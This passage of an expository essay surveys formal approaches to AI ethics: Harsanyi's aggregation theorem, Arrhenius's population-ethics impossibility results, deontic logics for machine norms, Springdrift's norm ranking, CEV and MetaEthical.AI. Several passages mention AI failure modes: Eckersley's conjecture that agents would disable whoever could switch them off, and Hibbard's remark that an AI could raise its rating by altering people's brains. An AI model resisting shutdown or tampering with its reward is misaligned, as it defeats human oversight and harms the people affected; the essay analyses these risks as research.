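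Harsanyi never accepted the objection, and accused Sen of a "rather elaborate and cumbersome camouflage operation". Greaves, who calls the dispute "a semantic storm in a teacup", defends Harsanyi by arguing that "twice as much well-being" may have had no exact meaning before decision theory. If someone tells us that one box is twice the size of another, we can ask whether they mean its height, the area of a side or its volume. Similarly, we may know which of two lives is better without there being any fact about how much better it is. If so, Harsanyi was free to use lotteries to fix a scale, and on that scale utilitarianism follows, at least with weights.

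If Greaves is right, Harsanyi's argument is partly a matter of definition. His axioms establish that overall value is a sum of individual utilities, but it is a sum of well-being only if we choose to measure well-being on the same scale. A prioritarian could accept all of this and keep recommending exactly the same policies under another name.

### When the axioms conflict

Harsanyi's theorem concerns a fixed group of people. Axioms that look as modest as his contradict each other when we compare populations of different sizes. Let a life with nothing good or bad in it have a welfare of 0, so that any life above 0 is worth living.

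| Population | Members | Total welfare | Average welfare |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 100 people at 10 | 1,000 | 10 |
| A+ | 100 people at 10 and 100 at 2 | 1,200 | 6 |
| B | 200 people at 7 | 1,400 | 7 |

A+ contains everyone in A, just as well off as before, and another 100 people whose lives are worth living. According to the Mere Addition Principle, A+ is not worse than A. B has as many people as A+ and more welfare, shared equally, so B is better than A+ according to a second principle, Non-Anti-Egalitarianism. If we can rank any two populations and the ranking is transitive, B is better than A.

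That may be acceptable. But adding 99,900 people at 0.01 to A instead brings the total to 1,999. By the same reasoning, 100,000 people at 0.02, with a total of 2,000, are better than 100 people at 10. Derek Parfit named the general version the Repugnant Conclusion: for any population with excellent lives, some much larger population whose lives are barely worth living is better.

Arrhenius (2000) examines several attempts to avoid it in *An Impossibility Theorem for Welfarist Axiologies*. Ranking populations by average welfare makes A+ worse than A, which violates the Mere Addition Principle. Yew-Kwang Ng's compromise multiplies the average by a number that grows by less with each person added: 1 for one person, 1.9 for two, 2.71 for three. Suppose one person has a welfare of 100. Adding two people at 1 gives a score of 2.71 × 34, or about 92, while adding one person at −1 gives 1.9 × 49.5,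 or about 94. So Ng's rule here ranks creating one life that is worse than nothing above creating two that are worth living.

Arrhenius has proved that no rule can avoid all such results. One of his simpler theorems appears in Eckersley (2019), in *Impossibility and Uncertainty Theorems in AI Value Alignment*. It has four conditions, which apply when other things are equal:

- **Quality.** Some perfectly equal population with very high welfare is at least as good as any population with very low positive welfare.
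- **Dominance Addition.** Making everyone better off and also adding lives worth living doesn't make a population worse.
- **Inequality Aversion.** Take any high, middle and low levels of welfare, and any group at the high level. There is a larger group at the low level such that it would be at least as good if everyone in both groups were at the middle level.
- **Egalitarian Dominance.** If two populations are the same size, one is perfectly equal, and everyone in it is better off than everyone in the other, then it is better.

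To see the contradiction, suppose the population that Quality requires is 100 people at 10, though any size or level would do. Now suppose we raise them to 11 and add a huge number of people at 0.01. Dominance Addition implies that this is not worse. If we added enough people, Inequality Aversion implies that it would be at least as good for everyone to be at 0.02, and Egalitarian Dominance implies that it would be better still for everyone to be at 0.03. So a population at 0.03 is better than 100 people at 10, which contradicts Quality.

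Some philosophers accept the Repugnant Conclusion and give up Quality. In *The Impossibility of a Satisfactory Population Ethics*, Arrhenius (2011) makes this response harder to defend by proving a theorem that replaces Quality with a weaker condition. This condition rules out a worse result, in which the population ranked as better contains any number of people in agony and a vast number whose lives are barely worth living. Ranking populations by total welfare leads to this result too. Arrhenius concludes that our considered moral beliefs are "mutually inconsistent".

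This theorem assumes that a finite number of small steps can take us from an excellent life to a barely good one. One can avoid the theorem by denying this assumption and adopting a rule that gives a high enough quality of life priority over any number of lesser lives. In *The Impossibility of a Satisfactory Population Prospect Axiology*, Elliott Thornley (2021) shows that this response fails against versions of the theorems for choices with uncertain results, which include all real choices.

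### Eckersley's case against one precise objective

An AI system with a utility function ranks every pair of outcomes as better, worse or equal. Peter Eckersley, a computer scientist, argued that such a system must therefore violate at least one of Arrhenius's conditions. He thought this mattered well before anyone builds a superintelligence. A program that divides doctors' time, laboratory tests and money among patients already trades the length of some lives against the quality of others, and its choices may affect who is born.

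Letting the system learn its objective from people doesn't help if it still learns a single complete ranking. People's answers to a series of paired comparisons may also contain the contradiction. Weighting rival moral theories and combining them doesn't help either, since the result is again one ranking. The formula Petersen took from Bostrom, which averages over possible utility functions, has the same problem. Eckersley grants that we could accept one of the unwelcome results, but thinks it would be irresponsible to build one into a machine while people disagree so much about which to accept.

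He proposes giving high-stakes systems uncertain objectives, in one of two forms. A *partial order* lets the system judge that neither of two outcomes is better and that they aren't equal either. In the four-condition proof, the system might decline to compare two of the populations. But it has to leave at least two comparisons undecided to avoid the contradiction, because if it declines only one, the other three together imply an answer to it.

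In an *uncertain ordering*, the system gives a probability that one outcome is better than another. Any consistent ranking violates at least one of the four conditions, so their probabilities of failure must add up to at least 1, and at least one of them must be ¼ or more. In general, if a proof uses a cycle of n + 1 comparisons, at least one comparison has a probability of failure of 1/(n + 1) or more. The system could then take the action most likely to be best if it leads by a wide enough margin, and otherwise ask a person.

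But a system that has to act will still sometimes do what one of the conditions forbids. Arrhenius showed that his theorems can be restated in terms of what one ought to choose, and then every available action is wrong. Eckersley accepts that a system cannot avoid violations, even if it commits them only through inaction. He hopes that an uncertain system will at least not sacrifice the same value every time.

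More broadly, he conjectures that powerful agents whose objectives are certain and open-ended will almost always try to disable other agents, and that agents with uncertain objectives won't, unless the others probably threaten a wide range of objectives. He proves neither conjecture, and the exception is serious, because someone who can switch a machine off threatens nearly any objective it might turn out to have.

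Work on Harsanyi's theorem has made partial orders more precise, though only for fixed populations. In *Harsanyi's Aggregation Theorem with Incomplete Preferences*, Danan, Gajdos and Tallon use a set of utility functions, instead of one, to represent a person who can't rank everything. They show that society then has a set of functions as well, each built from a weighted sum of individual ones. *Agreement with reservation of judgment under risk* (2026) adds a principle and proves a converse, that every combination of individual functions must be reflected in society's set. If Ann has two utility functions and Ben has three, there are six combinations, and a planner can't make the objective more precise by ignoring some of them.

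*Does climate change policy depend importantly on population ethics?* points out that the rival theories might all agree on a particular policy, which would make the paradoxes irrelevant to that decision. A machine with a precise but imperfect objective might do no harm in such cases, but someone would still have to check that the theories agreed on a given decision.

### Rejecting an axiom or accepting the result

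When a theorem seems unacceptable, some people reject an axiom and others give up the judgement it conflicts with. Epstein and Segal kept their judgement about the coin and rejected independence. *Harsanyi's Social Aggregation Theorem and what it means for CEV*, a forum post for people designing Friendly AI, recommends keeping Harsanyi's axioms, which it calls "extremely rudimentary", and giving up the feeling that equality should count separately, which it calls "untrustworthy". In an online discussion of Thornley's paper, Dean Spears suggested that philosophers stop requiring a satisfactory theory to avoid the Repugnant Conclusion, and said that a satisfactory theory is then possible. Thornley agreed that a theory could imply the conclusion and still be satisfactory. Arrhenius, however, had found the arguments for accepting the conclusion "less than satisfactory".

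Logic can't settle these disagreements. A valid proof shows that the premises and the denial of the conclusion can't all be true, which leaves us free to accept the conclusion or reject a premise. Moral axioms may therefore only summarise judgements we have already made. If we give up the independence axiom as soon as it conflicts with what we think about coin tosses, it can hardly have been a reason for any of our views about them.

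The same could be said of a scientific law, which also has to give way to a conflicting observation. But a law can still be evidence about cases nobody has looked at yet, and so can an axiom. Someone with no firm view about whether 200 people at 7 are better than 100 at 10 may reasonably be moved by the two principles that imply that they are. However, scientists can test a law against new observations of nature, whereas we can test an axiom only against more of our own judgements, which may share the same bias.

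Axioms can also give us reason to revise firm views. Suppose someone assumes that populations can be ranked consistently, and is 90 per cent confident in each of Arrhenius's four conditions. Her doubts add up to 40 per cent, but since at least one condition must be false, they should add up to at least 100. She has to become less confident in something, which she might never have noticed by thinking about one case at a time. The theorem doesn't settle where the extra doubt should go. She could put it all on Quality, rank populations by total welfare and accept the Repugnant Conclusion, or she could put it on Dominance Addition and rank them by average welfare.

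Harsanyi's proof works the same way. If she is 90 per cent confident in each of his three assumptions and in impartiality, she should be at least 60 per cent confident that tossing a coin for the prize is no better than giving it to Ann. If she is also 95 per cent sure that the toss is better, she has to revise at least one of these five opinions. Which one depends on how she came to hold them.

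## The case for writing ethical requirements as rules in logic

A designer can write rules for a machine without first settling disputes about moral axioms. People who disagree about why privacy matters can still agree that a care robot shouldn't open the curtains while someone is undressed. The designer can choose a set of norms, write them in logic, and use software to check whether they conflict and whether the machine obeys them. This doesn't violate Hume's Law, because the designer assumes the norms as premises instead of deriving them from facts.

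Sileno and Zurek (2026), in *Norms, Values, and other Ethical Constructs*, set out a simple version of this approach. Norms determine which actions are acceptable in each situation. An action either complies with a norm or violates it, whereas it can promote a value such as comfort to varying degrees. A machine can therefore rule out the unacceptable actions and then choose the best of those that remain. Sileno and Zurek add that rules about conduct take less monitoring than rules about results. Anyone can see whether a robot has opened a patient's curtains, but it may take weeks to find out whether the patient is better off.

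### Standard deontic logic

Standard deontic logic adds an operator O to ordinary logic. Oφ means that φ ought to be the case. Permission, Pφ, is short for ¬O¬φ, so something is permitted if its opposite isn't obligatory. Besides the laws of ordinary logic, the system has two axioms and a rule:

- **K:** O(φ → ψ) → (Oφ → Oψ). If it ought to be that ψ holds whenever φ does, and φ ought to hold, then ψ ought to hold.
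- **D:** Oφ → Pφ. Whatever is obligatory is permitted.
- **Necessitation:** if φ is a theorem, so is Oφ.

As in the proofs of Hume's Law, Oφ is true if φ holds in every ideal world. Axiom D guarantees at least one ideal world, so Oφ and O¬φ can't both be true. Farjami, Redondi and Valentino (2026) call this logic KD in *Logic-Parametric Neuro-Symbolic NLI*. In KD, "you are permitted to submit the assignment" follows from "you are obliged to submit the assignment" without any further premise.

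Some of its other theorems are odd. For example, mailing a letter entails mailing it or burning it, so if you ought to mail the letter, you ought to mail it or burn it. This result, known as Ross's paradox, is a minor problem, since someone who burns the letter still breaks the duty to mail it. A puzzle that Roderick Chisholm published in 1963 is more serious, because it uses a set of ordinary instructions that the logic can't represent correctly.

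### What to do after failing a duty

Piazza and Sabatini (2025), in *A Logic for Default Deontic Reasoning*, retell Chisholm's paradox with a manager and a budget:

1. The manager ought to review the budget.
2. If she reviews it, she ought to submit it for approval.
3. If she doesn't review it, she ought not to submit it.
4. She doesn't review it.

In English these sentences are consistent, and none of them follows from the others. Let r stand for reviewing and s for submitting. A natural translation is:

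1. O r
2. O(r → s)
3. ¬r → O¬s
4. ¬r

Lines 1 and 2 give Os by axiom K, and lines 3 and 4 give O¬s. Axiom D rules out having both, so the four lines contradict each other, and a machine that reasoned from them could prove of any act that the manager ought to do it.

Moving the operators doesn't help, because every combination either contradicts itself or makes at least one of the instructions redundant. If we write line 2 as r → Os, it follows from line 4 alone, because in ordinary logic an "if" sentence with a false first half is true. "If she reviews the budget, she ought to shred it" follows for the same reason. If we write line 3 as O(¬r → ¬s), it follows from line 1, and so does O(¬r → s).

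A conditional, or dyadic, logic repairs this. O(ψ/φ) means that ψ ought to hold, given φ. Farjami and colleagues describe a version that ranks the possible worlds from best to worst, and O(ψ/φ) is true if ψ holds in the best worlds where φ holds. One suitable ranking for the manager is this:

| Rank | Reviews the budget | Submits it |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Yes | Yes |
| 2 | No | No |
| 3 | Yes | No |
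| 4 | No | Yes |

She reviews the budget in the best world, so she ought to review it. The best world where she reviews it is one where she also submits it, and the best world where she doesn't review it is one where she doesn't submit it. All three instructions are true even if she never opens the file. They are also independent. For example, swapping ranks 2 and 4 makes the third instruction false but leaves the others true. Standard deontic logic sorts worlds only into ideal and not ideal, so it can't draw these distinctions or express that one failure is worse than another.

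The drawback of this repair is that, in the simplest dyadic logics, "she doesn't review it" and "given that she doesn't review it, she ought not to submit it" don't entail that she ought not to submit it. If they did, and if the first two instructions also entailed that she ought to submit it, the contradiction would return. The logic of Carmo and Jones, which both Singh and the Isabelle version of Gewirth's argument use, solves this by distinguishing ideal obligations from actual ones. Ideally, the manager ought to review the budget and submit it. As things actually are, she ought not to submit it, and someone deciding what to do now needs to know this actual obligation.

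### Rules with exceptions

In ordinary logic, adding a premise never removes a conclusion, but a new fact can change what an everyday rule requires. In an example from Plato's *Republic*, one ought to return what one has borrowed, but not if it is a weapon and the lender has gone mad.

Piazza and Sabatini handle exceptions by attaching two lists to each rule, one of things that must follow from what we know and one of things that must not. They illustrate this with the rule that a male who prays ought to wear tefillin, small leather boxes containing verses of scripture, unless it is night. For the rule to apply, it must follow from what we know that the person prays and is male, and it must not follow that it is night. If we then learn that it is night, the obligation no longer holds.

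The rule "wear tefillin unless it is night" applies even when nobody knows what time it is, because "it is night" doesn't follow from what we know. "Wear tefillin if it is day" would not apply then. The difference could be dangerous in a hospital, where "give the drug unless the patient is allergic" would apply to a patient whose allergies nobody has checked.

When a specific rule should override a general one, Piazza and Sabatini write the specific case into the general rule as an exception. For example, you ordinarily ought not to kill Fido the dog, but you ought to if Fido is attacking a child, so the general rule gets the exception "unless Fido is attacking a child". Someone has to compare every pair of rules to find all such cases, and 100 rules make 4,950 pairs.

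Piazza and Sabatini also offer their own solution to Chisholm's paradox, which allows only obligations that are consistent with the facts. Once the manager has failed to review the budget, her duty to review it no longer follows, and only the duty not to submit it remains. But another of their examples needs a duty that still holds after someone breaks it. People ought not to double-park, and anyone who double-parks when they ought not to must pay a fine. If the duty lapsed as soon as someone broke it, nobody would ever owe the fine, so here they drop the consistency requirement. Whoever writes the rules has to decide for each duty whether to require consistency with the facts.

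### Finding rules that conflict

Suppose a care robot has two rules:

- If the user asks, open the curtains. (a → o)
- If the user is undressed, do not open the curtains. (u → ¬o)

A satisfiability checker is a program that searches for a way to make every sentence in a set true. Given only these two rules, it finds one in which nobody asks and the curtains stay closed. To expose the conflict, we have to add a and u, which make both rules apply. The robot must now both open the curtains and not open them, so the checker reports that the set can't be satisfied. This matches Sileno and Zurek's definition of an unresolved conflict, a state in which no action is acceptable.

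The software can also find the situation for us by searching for a state that meets the conditions of two rules with opposite requirements. With 20 yes-or-no conditions there are more than a million possible states, so a person could easily miss the one where the rules conflict. Here, changing the request rule to "if the user asks and is not undressed, open the curtains" removes the conflict.

Some conflicts between rules appear only when we add facts about the world. In Plato's dialogue *Euthyphro*, the title character is prosecuting his father for murder. "Euthyphro ought to prosecute his father" and "Euthyphro ought not to dishonour his father" are compatible until we add that prosecuting a father dishonours him. A checker that lacks this fact will miss the conflict.

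In standard deontic logic, Euthyphro's duties and the fact about dishonour produce a contradiction. In Piazza and Sabatini's system, we can derive either duty but not both together. This keeps the reasoning consistent but doesn't resolve the conflict, so Euthyphro still has to decide what to do.

### Vague conditions

Assadi and Inverardi (2026), in *Fuzzy Representation of Norms*, work with a fuller version of the curtain rule. The robot opens the curtains on request, unless the user is undressed, in which case it refuses and explains why, unless the user is highly distressed, in which case it opens them after all. Earlier formalisations read "unless" as "or". But "the robot opens the curtains or the user is undressed" is also true when the robot opens them on someone undressed, and with two exceptions it isn't clear how to group the parts. Assadi and Inverardi replace "unless" with tests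 in a fixed order:

*If the user is dressed, open the curtains. Otherwise, if the user is not highly distressed, do not open them. Otherwise, open them.*

This is no longer ambiguous. However, the robot's explanation to the user, which the original rule required, has dropped out.

"Dressed" and "highly distressed" are still vague, so Assadi and Inverardi use fuzzy logic, in which a sentence can be true to any degree from 0 to 1. The user decides how much each type of clothing counts towards being dressed, for instance 0.4 for a top, 0.5 for trousers or a skirt and 1 for a dress. The user also sets a threshold, here 0.8. A top and trousers add up to 0.9, so the user is dressed. One sock and a hat add up to only about 0.2, so the user is not. A second pair of socks adds nothing, because only the highest score within each type counts.

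The robot estimates distress from age, blood pressure, heart rate and temperature. Each has three levels, which makes 81 combinations, and someone has to label each combination as low (0.2), medium (0.5) or high (0.8) distress. A reading can partly match several combinations, so the final score is a weighted average:

D* = Σ wᵢDᵢ / Σ wᵢ

Here Dᵢ is the distress score of combination i, and wᵢ measures how well the user's readings fit it, based on the reading that fits worst. If the medium combinations have a total weight of 0.55 and the high ones 0.45, the score is 0.55 × 0.5 + 0.45 × 0.8 = 0.635.

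In Assadi and Inverardi's example of a user with this score, the robot opens the curtains even if the user is undressed, because the threshold for high distress is 0.6. With a threshold of 0.65, halfway between the scores for medium and high, it would keep them closed. For borderline users, the choice between privacy and relief therefore depends on where someone sets the threshold. The measurements also may not reflect distress, since a fever can raise temperature and heart rate in someone who is calm.

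### Kant's test as a program

Writing a separate rule for every kind of act takes a lot of work, and the rules cover only what the people writing them thought of. Formalising Kant's test could avoid this, since the same test applies to any maxim. Singh took this approach in a 2022 proof about lying, though a person still had to supply a definition of lying and an assumption about trust.

Olson leaves out the circumstances that Singh included in a maxim, because people could tailor them to get the verdict they want. A maxim in Olson's logic has the form For(act, purpose). Anyone who acts on it performs the act, wills the purpose, and takes the act to be a cause of the purpose. The test has three steps:

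1. Turn the maxim into a universal law by replacing the names with variables. "Karli makes Jan a false promise to get money for travel" becomes "everyone who wants money for travel makes someone a false promise".
2. Suppose that Karli wills this law and also wills her own maxim.
3. If a contradiction follows, the maxim is impermissible. If none does, it is permissible.

Olson proves that three maxims are impermissible:

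| Maxim | Facts a person supplies | Contradiction |
|---|---|---|
| Make a false promise to get money for travel | Someone else wants money for travel. A promise brings money only if the other person believes it. People believe promises only if nobody makes false ones. | The promise brings the money and does not. |
| Murder a rival candidate to get a job and hold it securely | Someone else wants to be hired ahead of Karli. Murder brings a secure job only if nobody murders the murderer. | The murder secures the job and does not. |
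| Never help anyone, to have time for leisure | Everyone wants leisure. Nobody stays alive without some help. | Karli is alive and is not. |

The proof about helping also uses a rule that only a living person can will anything. It shows only that Karli must help someone at some point, whereas the other two proofs show that an act is prohibited outright when she does it for the purpose in question. A surgeon who cuts into a willing patient to save the patient's life passes the test, while a plain rule against harm would need an exception for surgery.

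The false-promise proof, however, does not depend on the universal law. According to the last fact in that row, a single false promise anywhere destroys everyone's trust. Karli's own promise is false, so nobody will believe it, and her maxim contradicts itself even if nobody else adopts it. Olson acknowledges that promising survives occasional breaches, and plans to extend the logic with words like "few" and "most". One false promise could then succeed while universal false promising failed, as Kant's argument requires.

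The murder proof does use the universal law, but it depends on Karli's purpose. If she simply wants her rival dead, murder would still achieve this in a world where everyone who wanted someone dead committed murder. Deriving a contradiction would then require a further fact, such as that somebody wants Karli dead. It would be strange if the permissibility of murder depended on whether the murderer had enemies.

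### Priorities in Springdrift

Another way to deal with conflicting norms is to rank them in advance. *Springdrift* (Brady, 2026) describes a system that runs AI agents over weeks or months and ranks their norms with a small calculus adapted from Lawrence Becker's *A New Stoicism* (1998). Brady chose Becker's ethics because its axioms are easy to formalise, and doesn't claim that Stoic ethics is uniquely correct.

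Before an agent acts, a scoring step estimates how far the action departs from what its operator wants. If the score is low, the action goes ahead. Otherwise the system expresses the concerns as user-side norms and compares each with the system-side norms, which the operator has written in advance. Every norm has a level, a strength (required, ought or indifferent) and a label for whether it can be fulfilled.

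There are 14 levels. The highest is ethical or moral, at 6000, followed by legal (5000), prudential (4500), social and political (4000), physical safety (3500), environmental (3000), community (2500) and professional ethics (2000). Economic norms (1500), etiquette (1000) and operational matters (100) are near the bottom. Six axioms then settle each comparison:

1. **Futility.** A norm that is impossible to fulfil has no force.
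2. **Indifference.** A norm marked "indifferent" has no weight.
3. **Absolute prohibition.** No user norm can override a system norm that is ethical and required.
4. **Moral priority.** Between different levels, the higher one wins.
5. **Moral rank.** At the same level, required beats ought.
6. **Normative openness.** If none of these applies, the two norms are compatible.

In Brady's main example, someone asks the agent to send a report to an outside client before the operator has reviewed it. On the user's side are a professional requirement and an operational ought. The comparisons come out like this:

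| | System: professional, required | System: legal, required | System: ethical, ought |
|---|---|---|---|
| **User: professional, required** | Compatible | System wins | System wins |
| **User: operational, ought** | System wins | System wins | System wins |

A further set of rules derives a verdict from these results. One rule prohibits an action if a norm at the legal level or above has won by moral priority. The legal requirement has won, so the agent refuses. The log lists every axiom the agent used, so an operator can see exactly why it refused, which is rarely possible when a language model makes the judgement alone.

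But another of Brady's examples applies the same verdict rule differently. A user's request for research on European AI law counts as an operational ought. The system's legal and ethical norms outrank it, as in the report example, but this time the verdict is that the agent may proceed. Brady explains that the rule is meant to catch cases where a *user's* norm overrides the system's. On that reading, the rule wouldn't have stopped the report either, because the system's norms outranked the user's there too.

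The axioms use only each norm's level, strength and possibility, not what it requires. They can rank a request for research below the law, but they can't show that the research breaks no law. A satisfiability check would show this, provided that someone had written down what the law forbids. The fixed ranking also has results that an operator might not want. For example, a legal ought outranks a physical-safety requirement because level is compared before strength.

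Brady tested the calculus on all 7,056 pairs of norms and found that it always gave an answer, and the same answer each time. The futility axiom settled exactly half the pairs. Half of all norms are impossible to fulfil, so the axiom would have settled three quarters of the pairs if it applied whenever either norm was impossible. The program therefore seems to check only one side of each pair.

### Comparing logics in one system

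Logicians could test competing deontic logics on the same examples much more easily if each logic didn't need its own software. Benzmüller, Fuenmayor and Pasetto (2026), in *Mathematical Proof Assistants for Teaching Logic*, describe a method for this, LogiKEy, which they have used in teaching for more than a decade. It defines other logics inside one expressive language, classical higher-order logic. Fuenmayor and Benzmüller used the same technique for Gewirth's argument.

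To define standard deontic logic in this way, we treat a sentence φ as a function that is true or false at each possible world. R(w, v) means that v is ideal from the standpoint of w. The definition of obligation is then

(Oφ)(w) = for every v, if R(w, v) then φ(v)

Axiom K follows from this without further assumptions. Axiom D follows if every world has at least one ideal world. Without that condition, the model finder Nitpick can search for a counterexample, such as a world with no ideal worlds. Everything is obligatory in such a world, because no ideal world exists where anything fails, and nothing is permitted. We can get a dyadic logic by replacing the definition with one that ranks worlds. The same provers and model finders work for both logics, so we can formalize the story of the manager and the budget in each and compare the results. Benzmüller and colleagues use Chisholm's paradox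 in their course to lead students from the first logic to the dyadic one.

LogiKEy has four layers: higher-order logic at the bottom, then the logics defined in it, then theories of a subject such as traffic law, and finally particular cases. A lawyer can work on the theory while a logician changes the logic underneath. One objection is that everything still rests on classical logic, so the comparison isn't neutral. Benzmüller and colleagues reply that they chose higher-order logic for its expressiveness and its software, and that users can question even this choice.

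Farjami and colleagues used LogiKEy to test four logics on 103 short arguments, many of them from medical ethics. In one, a patient confused by a high fever refuses a simple treatment that would save his life, and the conclusion is that you ought to give it. A language model translated the premises, the conclusion and an explanation into logic, and Isabelle checked whether the conclusion followed. If it didn't, the model could revise the explanation up to three times.

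GPT-4o with KD did best, producing a valid explanation for 80 of the 103 arguments. First-order logic, which has no operator for obligation, did worst overall but was better on common-sense reasoning. Surprisingly, KD, which can't handle Chisholm's paradox, beat two dyadic logics that can, probably partly because the models made more mistakes in writing the dyadic formulas. Both models tested, GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V1, are now old, so newer ones might well reverse the order.

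As with Singh's proof, Isabelle checked only whether the conclusions followed from the premises. It would also accept a proof that you ought to let the feverish patient die, if given the premise that you must honour every refusal, however confused the patient is.

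## The case for defining friendliness by reference to human values

A machine that follows written rules goes wrong wherever the people who wrote them forgot something. Some researchers would therefore write down a procedure for finding out what people want and use the results as the requirements. Similarly, someone who leaves her money to "my grandchildren" in her will doesn't have to list them. The will also covers a grandchild born after she signs it, though she does have to decide whether a step-grandchild counts.

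### From Friendly AI to extrapolated volition

*Creating Friendly AI 1.0* (Yudkowsky, 2001) doesn't list what a Friendly AI should do, partly because that depends on facts. Yudkowsky imagined a planet where people fight bitterly over which side of the road to drive on. The Dexters believe driving on the right causes fewer accidents, and the Sinisters believe the same about the left. Both want fewer accidents, so a Friendly traffic controller should send cars to whichever side is safer.

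Yudkowsky also worried about mistakes in values. He thought a perfect Friendly AI would act well even if all its programmers were wrong about what friendly action is, which it couldn't do by applying their definition. But we recognise unfriendly behaviour without a definition. For example, we would see that an AI was wrong to turn the solar system into computer hardware to solve a mathematical problem. An AI that fully understood how our minds make such judgements might also be able to make them without a definition.

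Three years later, Yudkowsky (2004), in *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, proposed a procedure. In his example, Fred wants a diamond, believes it is in box A, and asks for box A. The diamond is in box B. Fred's decision is for A, but his *volition* is for B, because he would choose B if he knew the facts. Coherent extrapolated volition (CEV) applies the same idea to all of humanity. It is our wish under these conditions:

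- **"If we knew more."** Fred would ask for box B.
- **"Thought faster."** Someone who plans to get a banana with an elaborate system of ropes and sticks would see a simpler way after another week's thought.
- **"Were more the people we wished we were."** Fred decides to kill Steve because he hates him. But Fred also believes that hatred never justifies killing, and hopes to outgrow his own. The killing is not part of his volition.
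- **"Had grown up farther together."** People shape one another, so the procedure shouldn't predict what each of us would become alone in a padded cell.
- **"Where the extrapolation converges rather than diverges."** If our future wishes depend on decisions we haven't made yet, the AI should leave those options open.
- **"Where our wishes cohere rather than interfere."** The AI acts on what people agree about. This isn't a majority vote, since a strong, settled preference of 10 per cent of humanity might outweigh a weak, confused preference of 60 per cent.
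- **"Extrapolated as we wish that extrapolated."** The procedure leaves out any desire that Fred would not want it to count.
- **"Interpreted as we wish that interpreted."** The procedure can rewrite or replace itself if that is what we would want.

Yudkowsky describes how an extrapolation can become unreliable in terms of spread (unpredictability), muddle (self-contradiction) and distance (how hard it would be to explain the result to the person as they are now). As these increase, he wanted the case for doing something to weaken faster than the case for preventing something. Suppose there is an 80 per cent chance that our distant future selves will value cheesecake enormously, for reasons we can't understand. The AI shouldn't fill our lives with cheesecake, but it should probably stop people from destroying the cheesecakes we have. If humanity's wishes are too chaotic to extrapolate at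 all, the AI should stop or call a programmer.

He gave several reasons for not programming an AI with a list of moral principles. One is that the list would be too short. Suppose we represent human values, very roughly, as a sum:

U(x) = U₁(x) + U₂(x) + … + U₂₄₅(x)

Ten commandments would at best give the AI rough copies of U₁ to U₁₀, and it would sacrifice the other 235 components of human values whenever that helped with the first ten. It might keep us from harm by taking away our liberty, like the robots in the story *With Folded Hands*. Such principles also make sense only to someone who already has human emotions. An AI trained to make people smile, for example, might fill the solar system with tiny smiley faces. A fixed list would also preserve the moral mistakes of the people who wrote it. Slavery once seemed normal to many people, and some of what we do now may look as bad to our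 descendants.

Yudkowsky intended CEV only as a starting point, which humanity's extrapolated wishes could replace with something else. Within days of writing the essay, he decided that the rules about how much agreement the AI needs might not belong in the starting procedure, because they could make its first mistakes too hard to undo.

### How MetaEthical.AI finds values in a brain

Yudkowsky's extrapolation procedure takes in Fred's brain state, does "something complicated", and produces Fred's volition. June Ku has tried to define this step in a computer program called MetaEthical.AI. Ku explains in *Formal Metaethics and Metasemantics for AI Alignment* (2019) that the program assumes unlimited computing power and a complete causal model of the world, including the adult human brains in it. A causal model shows which things affect which, and therefore what would happen if one of them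 were different.

The program first looks for a decision algorithm that the brain carries out. Such an algorithm has beliefs and preferences, whereas the brain model has only physical states. Let B be the rule that takes the brain from one state to the next, let D be the corresponding rule for the algorithm, and let f translate brain states into states of the algorithm. The translation must satisfy

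f(B(s)) = D(f(s))

for every brain state s. In words, we must get the same result whether we let the brain run for a moment and then translate, or translate first and then run the algorithm.

Many algorithms could pass this test. Perhaps Fred wants the diamond and picks the box he thinks it is in. Or perhaps he wants an *empty* box and always picks the one he thinks least likely to be empty. Both descriptions predict the same choices in every situation, so we couldn't tell which is right by watching Fred. Ku's outline, *New MetaEthical.AI Summary and Q&A at UC Berkeley* (2019), adds further criteria. The best algorithm compresses the brain's behaviour well, explains as much of it as possible, has consistent probabilities, and is instrumentally rational, meaning that it chooses what it expects to serve its preferences. The second description fails the last criterion. Using these criteria amounts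 to interpreting people charitably, which seems reasonable but is an assumption that a brain scan could not confirm.

The program also has to work out what Fred's beliefs and preferences are about. In Ku's theory, the simplest mental contents refer to sensory states, and the rest are logical and causal combinations of these. "Diamond" might mean, very roughly, whatever causes certain sensations of glitter and hardness. In the discussion of *25 Min Talk on MetaEthical.AI with Questions from Stuart Armstrong* (2021), one reader objected that the same thermostat switch could be connected to a heater or an air conditioner, so studying the switch alone doesn't reveal the thermostat's goal. Ku replied that people, unlike thermostats, reason about the causes of their sensations, and that this reasoning lets them refer to things outside themselves.

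The next stage extrapolates Fred's preferences. Besides preferences about boxes and diamonds, he has higher-order ones about what to value and how to decide. The program simulates every possible continuation of Fred's life and combines the values he ends up with, weighting each continuation by three things:

- how likely it is
- how well its decisions satisfy his higher-order preferences
- how far it avoids changes in his values that have other causes, such as noise and bias.

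A version of Fred who gives up his hatred after reflection therefore counts for more than one who becomes cruel after a head injury. But if his higher-order preferences approved of revenge, he would probably keep his desire for it, because Ku's theory doesn't prescribe what those preferences should be.

Finally, the program restates everyone's values in terms of events in the world so that it can compare them, and looks for a compromise, which Ku likens to a centre of gravity. The first version could rank outcomes but not gambles. When a reader asked how it would choose between a middling outcome and an even chance of the best or the worst, Ku agreed that it should rank gambles too, as in Harsanyi's theorem.

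Ku published the program in setlX, a language close to set theory, and wrote automated tests for about 42 per cent of its procedures, mostly the easier ones. According to Ku, Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that produces a given object, is the only part that no computer could calculate exactly, and an approximation could replace it. The rest would take absurdly long to compute, so the program is best understood as a precise statement of a philosophical theory, which critics can examine line by line.

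### Asking people instead

Two other proposals ask people for their judgements instead of interpreting their brains. In *Ethical Artificial Intelligence*, Hibbard (2014) thinks that people can't write down their values accurately. He cites a survey of psychology by Muehlhauser and Helm (2012), in *Intelligence Explosion and Machine Ethics*. In one experiment, men chose which of two women's photographs they preferred, and the researchers sometimes secretly handed them the other one. Many of the men readily explained why they had chosen the photograph they had actually rejected. Hibbard also notes that translation programs that learned from large samples of text did better than those that used linguists' rules, and he expects learning to work better for values too.

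His design has two stages. The first system can only observe. It watches many people, each of whom talks to a separate assistant, and learns a model of the world that includes them. Before the second system acts, it uses the model to predict possible futures and asks the simulated people to rate each one from 0 to 1.

If it asked people as they would be in that future, the AI could raise its score by changing them, for example by operating on their brains so that they were pleased with everything. Hibbard acknowledges that his own suggestion from 2001, to reward AI for happy faces and voices, had this flaw. In the new design, a simulation of the person *as they are now* explores the simulated future and rates it:

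U(future) = (1/n) × Σ f(u_d(future))

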